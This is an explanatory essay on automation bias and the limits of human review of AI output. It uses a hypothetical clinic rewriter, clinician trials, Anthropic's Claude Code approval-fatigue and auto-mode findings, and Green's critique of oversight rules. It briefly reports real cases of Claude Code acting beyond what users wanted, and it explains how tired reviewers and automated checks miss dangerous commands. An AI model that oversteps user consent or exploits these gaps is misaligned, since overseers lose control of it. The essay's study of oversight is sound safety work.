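Loss of skill takes longer. Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation in 1983. The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to step in when the machine fails, which tends to happen on the hard cases. The clinic's nurse used to work out medicine schedules herself. Now the assistant produces them and she only reads them, and a nurse who joins next year may never have worked one out.

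### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested the first of these problems with a language model in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

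Physicians with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Using the model was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups used it. The training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect physicians from its errors.

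The comparison group received correct advice, though, so part of the gap could come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice. Other studies suggest that bad advice is harmful in itself. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy well below what people achieved unaided.

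Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A nurse at the clinic would have seen a much longer run of correct suggestions than the ten in the study.

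Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded 46 physicians' answers to dermatology questions, then showed them a model's answers with sources and let them change their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, and physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them.

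Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, but in only two of 25 when they saw no such support. The study did not assign good and bad sources at random, and physicians who were already partly persuaded may have rated the sources more generously. Still, the source links on the clinic's screen may pose a similar risk. If "Daily" comes with a link to the patient's "8 is fine", the link could make a wrong frequency more persuasive.

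Other evidence is more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which an image model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The error rate is close to the 2% invented for the clinic, and the pathologists could look at the tissue themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. A nurse who can see the raw conversation and the prescription is closer to the pathologists' position than one who sees only the rewrite.

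Doctors also don't necessarily copy what a model gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help and those of physicians who didn't, either overall or in five separate parts of the notes, including diagnosis and treatment plans. However, comparing groups of notes does not show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

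*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials in this field use written cases rather than live consultations. This seriously limits how well they can predict doctors' behaviour with a patient in the room. The limitation matters less for a nurse whose work consists of reading short written cases on a screen.

### What a high approval rate shows

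Coding agents provide the most data on approval fatigue, because some of them ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A careful user would approve most commands too, because most are harmless, so these rates alone don't show carelessness. The hypothetical month at the clinic shows how little we can learn from an approval rate. Suppose a nurse reviews all 800 medicine requests, 16 of which are wrong, and never stops a correct one.

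| What the nurse does | Wrong cases stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 16 | 98.0% |
| Catches 60% of errors | About 10 | 98.8% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% |

A perfect reviewer and one who never reads anything differ by two percentage points.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they can be critical when a decision is larger and less frequent. But they may reject plans for reasons of taste, so the rate is weak evidence of how well they spot danger. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and very experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Some experienced users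 had apparently replaced approving actions with monitoring the agent and interrupting it.

Testing whether reviewers are careless requires showing them a case they should reject. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a practice environment. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it had no effect. Testers stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

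The fall from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. None of the testers was protecting their own work. Anthropic also ran the study in support of a product that replaces most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if careful professionals did three times as well as the testers, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

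In the published counts, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those, or 5%. If the check and the testers had missed commands independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. The commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so the clinic should not multiply the two miss rates to estimate how often both would miss a command.

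It also should not conclude that software can replace the nurse. Anthropic found that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented to that particular action. Treating "8 is fine" as consent to a daily reminder would be the same mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

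### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

In an August 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond fatigue and that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite decades of research into automation, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

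The position paper reports no experiment that followed overseers of agents for months to see whether they got worse. Anthropic's figures cover single sessions, and a tester whose performance declined might recover after a night's sleep. The long-term claim is therefore plausible but unproven. Whether overseers are tired or losing skill matters to the clinic because breaks would only help with tiredness.

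Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If the clinic's developer did this, a tired nurse's approval of the daily methotrexate reminder would become an example in which dropping "Mondays" counted as success. The developer should train on approvals only after someone has checked a sample of them against the raw conversations.

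Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent asks permission to act, and that following a plan as it unfolds is much more demanding. This shows that adaptation will be harder but doesn't rule it out, and the experienced users who interrupted Claude Code more often may be an example of it.

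Reviewers need good explanations and records, but these may not be enough to keep human review effective. Explanations can be wrong or anchor a reviewer's judgment, and better tools don't make a long shift less tiring. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

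The last objection is that well-aligned models won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such models, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will inevitably fail sometimes. In the clinic, even a well-aligned rewriter can misread "8 is fine".

### Green's critique of oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that call for human review. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, others stressed human discretion, and a few required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that research supports none of these approaches.

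His examples show people erring both by trusting algorithms too much and by overriding them. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were, though the officers didn't have to follow the system. American judges overrode algorithmic advice, often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release.

Green argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than useless, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. It also shifts blame away from the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

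The clinic could easily do something similar. A manager who knows that the rewriter sometimes turns weekly medicines into daily ones might add a nurse's approval instead of fixing the rewriter. If a patient then took a weekly medicine every day for a week, the log would record the nurse's approval but not the manager's decision to leave the rewriter unfixed.

Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and, before adopting it, to show by experiment that people can oversee it. If reviewers would have to override a system often, he thinks its owner should improve it or stop using it. He also wants the public, or a body accountable to the public, to approve the decision to adopt an algorithm. A private clinic has no city council to approve its decision, but its board could require written evidence of how many of the system's errors the nurses catch.

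*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) is more hopeful about human oversight. It describes the research as mixed and tries to define the conditions under which oversight works. Green himself cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of a screening tool's errors, and he does not propose simply removing people.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, that a judge cannot check against a known answer. A nurse can check "daily" against "Mondays" and the prescription, and she has information the planner never received. Green's pessimism about people's ability to judge algorithms therefore applies less to her, provided she sees the raw conversation.

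This reply doesn't answer his point about blame, because managers can still blame even a very good reviewer. The clinic can reduce the problem by recording who chose the rewriter, who set the gate's conditions and who decided how many cases a nurse must read in an hour.

*Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma in which limiting an overseer's choices can make a system safer but leave the overseer with less real responsibility, and in extreme cases with only the role of scapegoat. The clinic's screen restricts the nurse by disabling "Approve" until someone resolves a conflict. That trade seems reasonable because she can still correct or reject the action. It would be unfair to hold her responsible if the software let her only approve.

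### Judging before seeing the answer

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers form their own view first. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with algorithms. The evidence from medicine is less clear. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* summarises, physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians all answered first but still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when the model's answer differed.

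The clinic can improve on that design by not relying on the nurse to defend her first answer. The screen could show her the conversation and the prescription, hide the planned action, and ask her to enter the frequency. Ordinary software would then compare her entry with the plan. If she enters "once a week, Mondays" and the plan is daily, the software would hold the reminder. She would only have to read what the patient wrote, rather than notice that a word is missing. If this takes 20 seconds for each of the 800 medicine requests, it adds about four and a half hours a month to the 40 she already spends.

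The software should require a nurse to give a reason before changing her entry to match the plan. Otherwise, a nurse who assumes the assistant is right could defer to it in one click.

### Warnings and other deliberate friction

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial, tested a warning on 72 physicians with AI training. The physicians worked through six cases with optional GPT-5.1 recommendations, and three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half the physicians saw the warning, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light colour, based on the average of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't see it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

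This is the best evidence here that a small change to a screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The lights also depend on the three models avoiding the first one's mistakes. If all of them took "8 is fine" as agreement to "daily", the nurse would see a green light beside a dangerous reminder. The clinic would be safer if the software showed only warnings and gave no sign of approval when it found nothing.

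Mitchell and colleagues suggest other kinds of friction, such as letting people decide whether to see the agent's answer, or asking them a question at a high-stakes moment. The question should be one that reviewers can't answer without reading, such as "Which of the patient's words set the frequency?" rather than "Are you sure?" Mitchell and colleagues don't report a trial of these ideas, and they acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Any question also becomes routine if it appears on every case, so the clinic might reserve it for medicines as dangerous as methotrexate.

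### Workload, rotation and practice

The strongest argument for limiting workload is the drop in Anthropic's study after 50 prompts. The clinic's 800 medicine requests a month come to about 40 a working day, which one nurse could read in two hours at three minutes each. Four half-hour sessions of ten cases would probably be better than one long sitting. Ten is a guess, because reading a case is different work from clicking on a prompt. The clinic should adjust the number once it has its own measurements.

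A limit of ten cases per session works only if the eleventh waits for another nurse or the next session. If it went through automatically, the limit would replace a tired nurse's review with no review.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, and between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They do not report how this affects the number of errors people catch. Rotation makes the clinic somewhat less efficient, since each nurse needs time to learn the cases. One likely advantage is that a new reviewer is not yet used to the assistant being right.

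Practice without AI is meant to prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The mammography study supports this indirectly: very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did. This shows that expertise is worth keeping, but it doesn't show that occasional practice preserves it. The clinic could have each nurse set up ten reminders a week directly from the raw conversation. These reminders would also provide fresh cases for checking the rewriter, so the practice would be useful even if the nurses' skills were never at risk.

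### Authority to refuse, and who gains from approval

A reviewer who cannot stop an action is of little use, but the London police and American judges show that people with authority do not always use it well. The clinic can remove penalties for stopping an action. Green notes that some agencies require staff to give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval when they override an algorithm, and he thinks these practices deserve testing. For medicine reminders, such rules could make rejection take five minutes when approval takes five seconds, which would push a busy nurse towards approving. The clinic could ask for the same brief note in both cases.

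The reviewer should also not benefit if the action goes ahead. Mitchell and colleagues call for this separation, and for removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. At the clinic, the manager whose budget depends on how many requests the assistant completes could not review them. The clinic also could not set the nurse a target of 30 cases an hour, because each case takes three minutes and the nurse would have to skip some of the reading to meet it. These precautions are sensible and draw on general experience of workplaces, but no trial has tested them in this setting.

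### Measuring what reviewers catch

These remedies may not work at a particular clinic, so the clinic needs to measure its *catch rate*, the share of wrong cases sent for review that reviewers detect. It can do this with *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed among real cases. To make one, a colleague takes an old request, changes one critical field in both the rewrite and the planned action, replaces the patient with an invented one, and adds the case to the review queue.

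If reviewers find 30 of 50 seeded errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. The number of wrong cases that get past review is then:

wrong cases the gate missed + (1 − catch rate) × wrong cases reviewed

In the invented month, 16 medicine rewrites are wrong.

| Gate | Catch rate | Wrong cases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sends all 16 to the nurse | 60% | About 6 |
| Misses 4 | 60% | About 9 |
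| Misses 4 | 80% | About 6 |

Fixing the gate would therefore do as much good as raising the catch rate from 60% to 80%, and changing software conditions is probably easier than making people a third better at noticing mistakes. But six wrong medicine reminders a month is still far too many if any of them could be for methotrexate, which is a good reason to follow Green's advice and stop using the rewriter for the most dangerous medicines.

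A catch rate means little unless we also count the correct cases that reviewers stop, since a nurse who rejects everything catches every error. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians both distrusted correct outputs and trusted wrong ones. If the nurse wrongly stopped 5% of the 784 correct medicine requests, about 39 patients a month would wait for correct reminders.

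The clinic can also check for fatigue by comparing catch rates at the start and end of a session, but fifty seeded errors are barely enough for this. If reviewers caught 18 of 25 early on and 12 of 25 later, the drop would look like fatigue, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time.

Teams can monitor review times and disagreement rates without seeding errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, reviews that take no longer when the case is more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A nurse who approves a 40-message conversation in four seconds has not read it, but most patterns are more ambiguous because experienced nurses also read faster. These patterns are therefore best used to decide where to seed more errors.

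### The risks of seeded errors and monitoring

A seeded error must never become a real reminder. Anthropic's testers saw a dangerous command that the computer never ran, and the clinic needs the same protection. Software should block every seeded case, whatever the nurse decides, and keep it out of real patients' records.

Seeding can also make review look more effective than it usually is. Adding 50 wrong cases to the 800 medicine requests would raise the share of wrong cases from one in 50 to about one in 13. A nurse who finds errors that often may stay more alert than she would in an ordinary month. Spreading the 50 cases over five months reduces this effect but delays the result. The errors should also vary, because a nurse who has found three daily methotrexate reminders will look for a fourth and may pay less attention to a wrong recipient.

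Staff have reason to dislike having their reviews monitored. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. A nurse whose pay depended on her catch rate could raise it by rejecting anything slightly unusual, but patients would then wait longer for correct reminders.

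The clinic should tell nurses that it uses seeded errors, but not which cases contain them, and agree beforehand who can see the results. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or more training. Reporting results for the whole team protects individuals a little, but not in a clinic with two nurses, so the clinic also needs to promise in writing not to use the results for discipline.

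The measurements can also protect nurses. A clinic that has measured a 60% catch rate knows that about six wrong-medicine cases a month will get through, even if every one reaches a reviewer. If one of these errors injures a patient, the clinic cannot reasonably describe the approval as one nurse's lapse.
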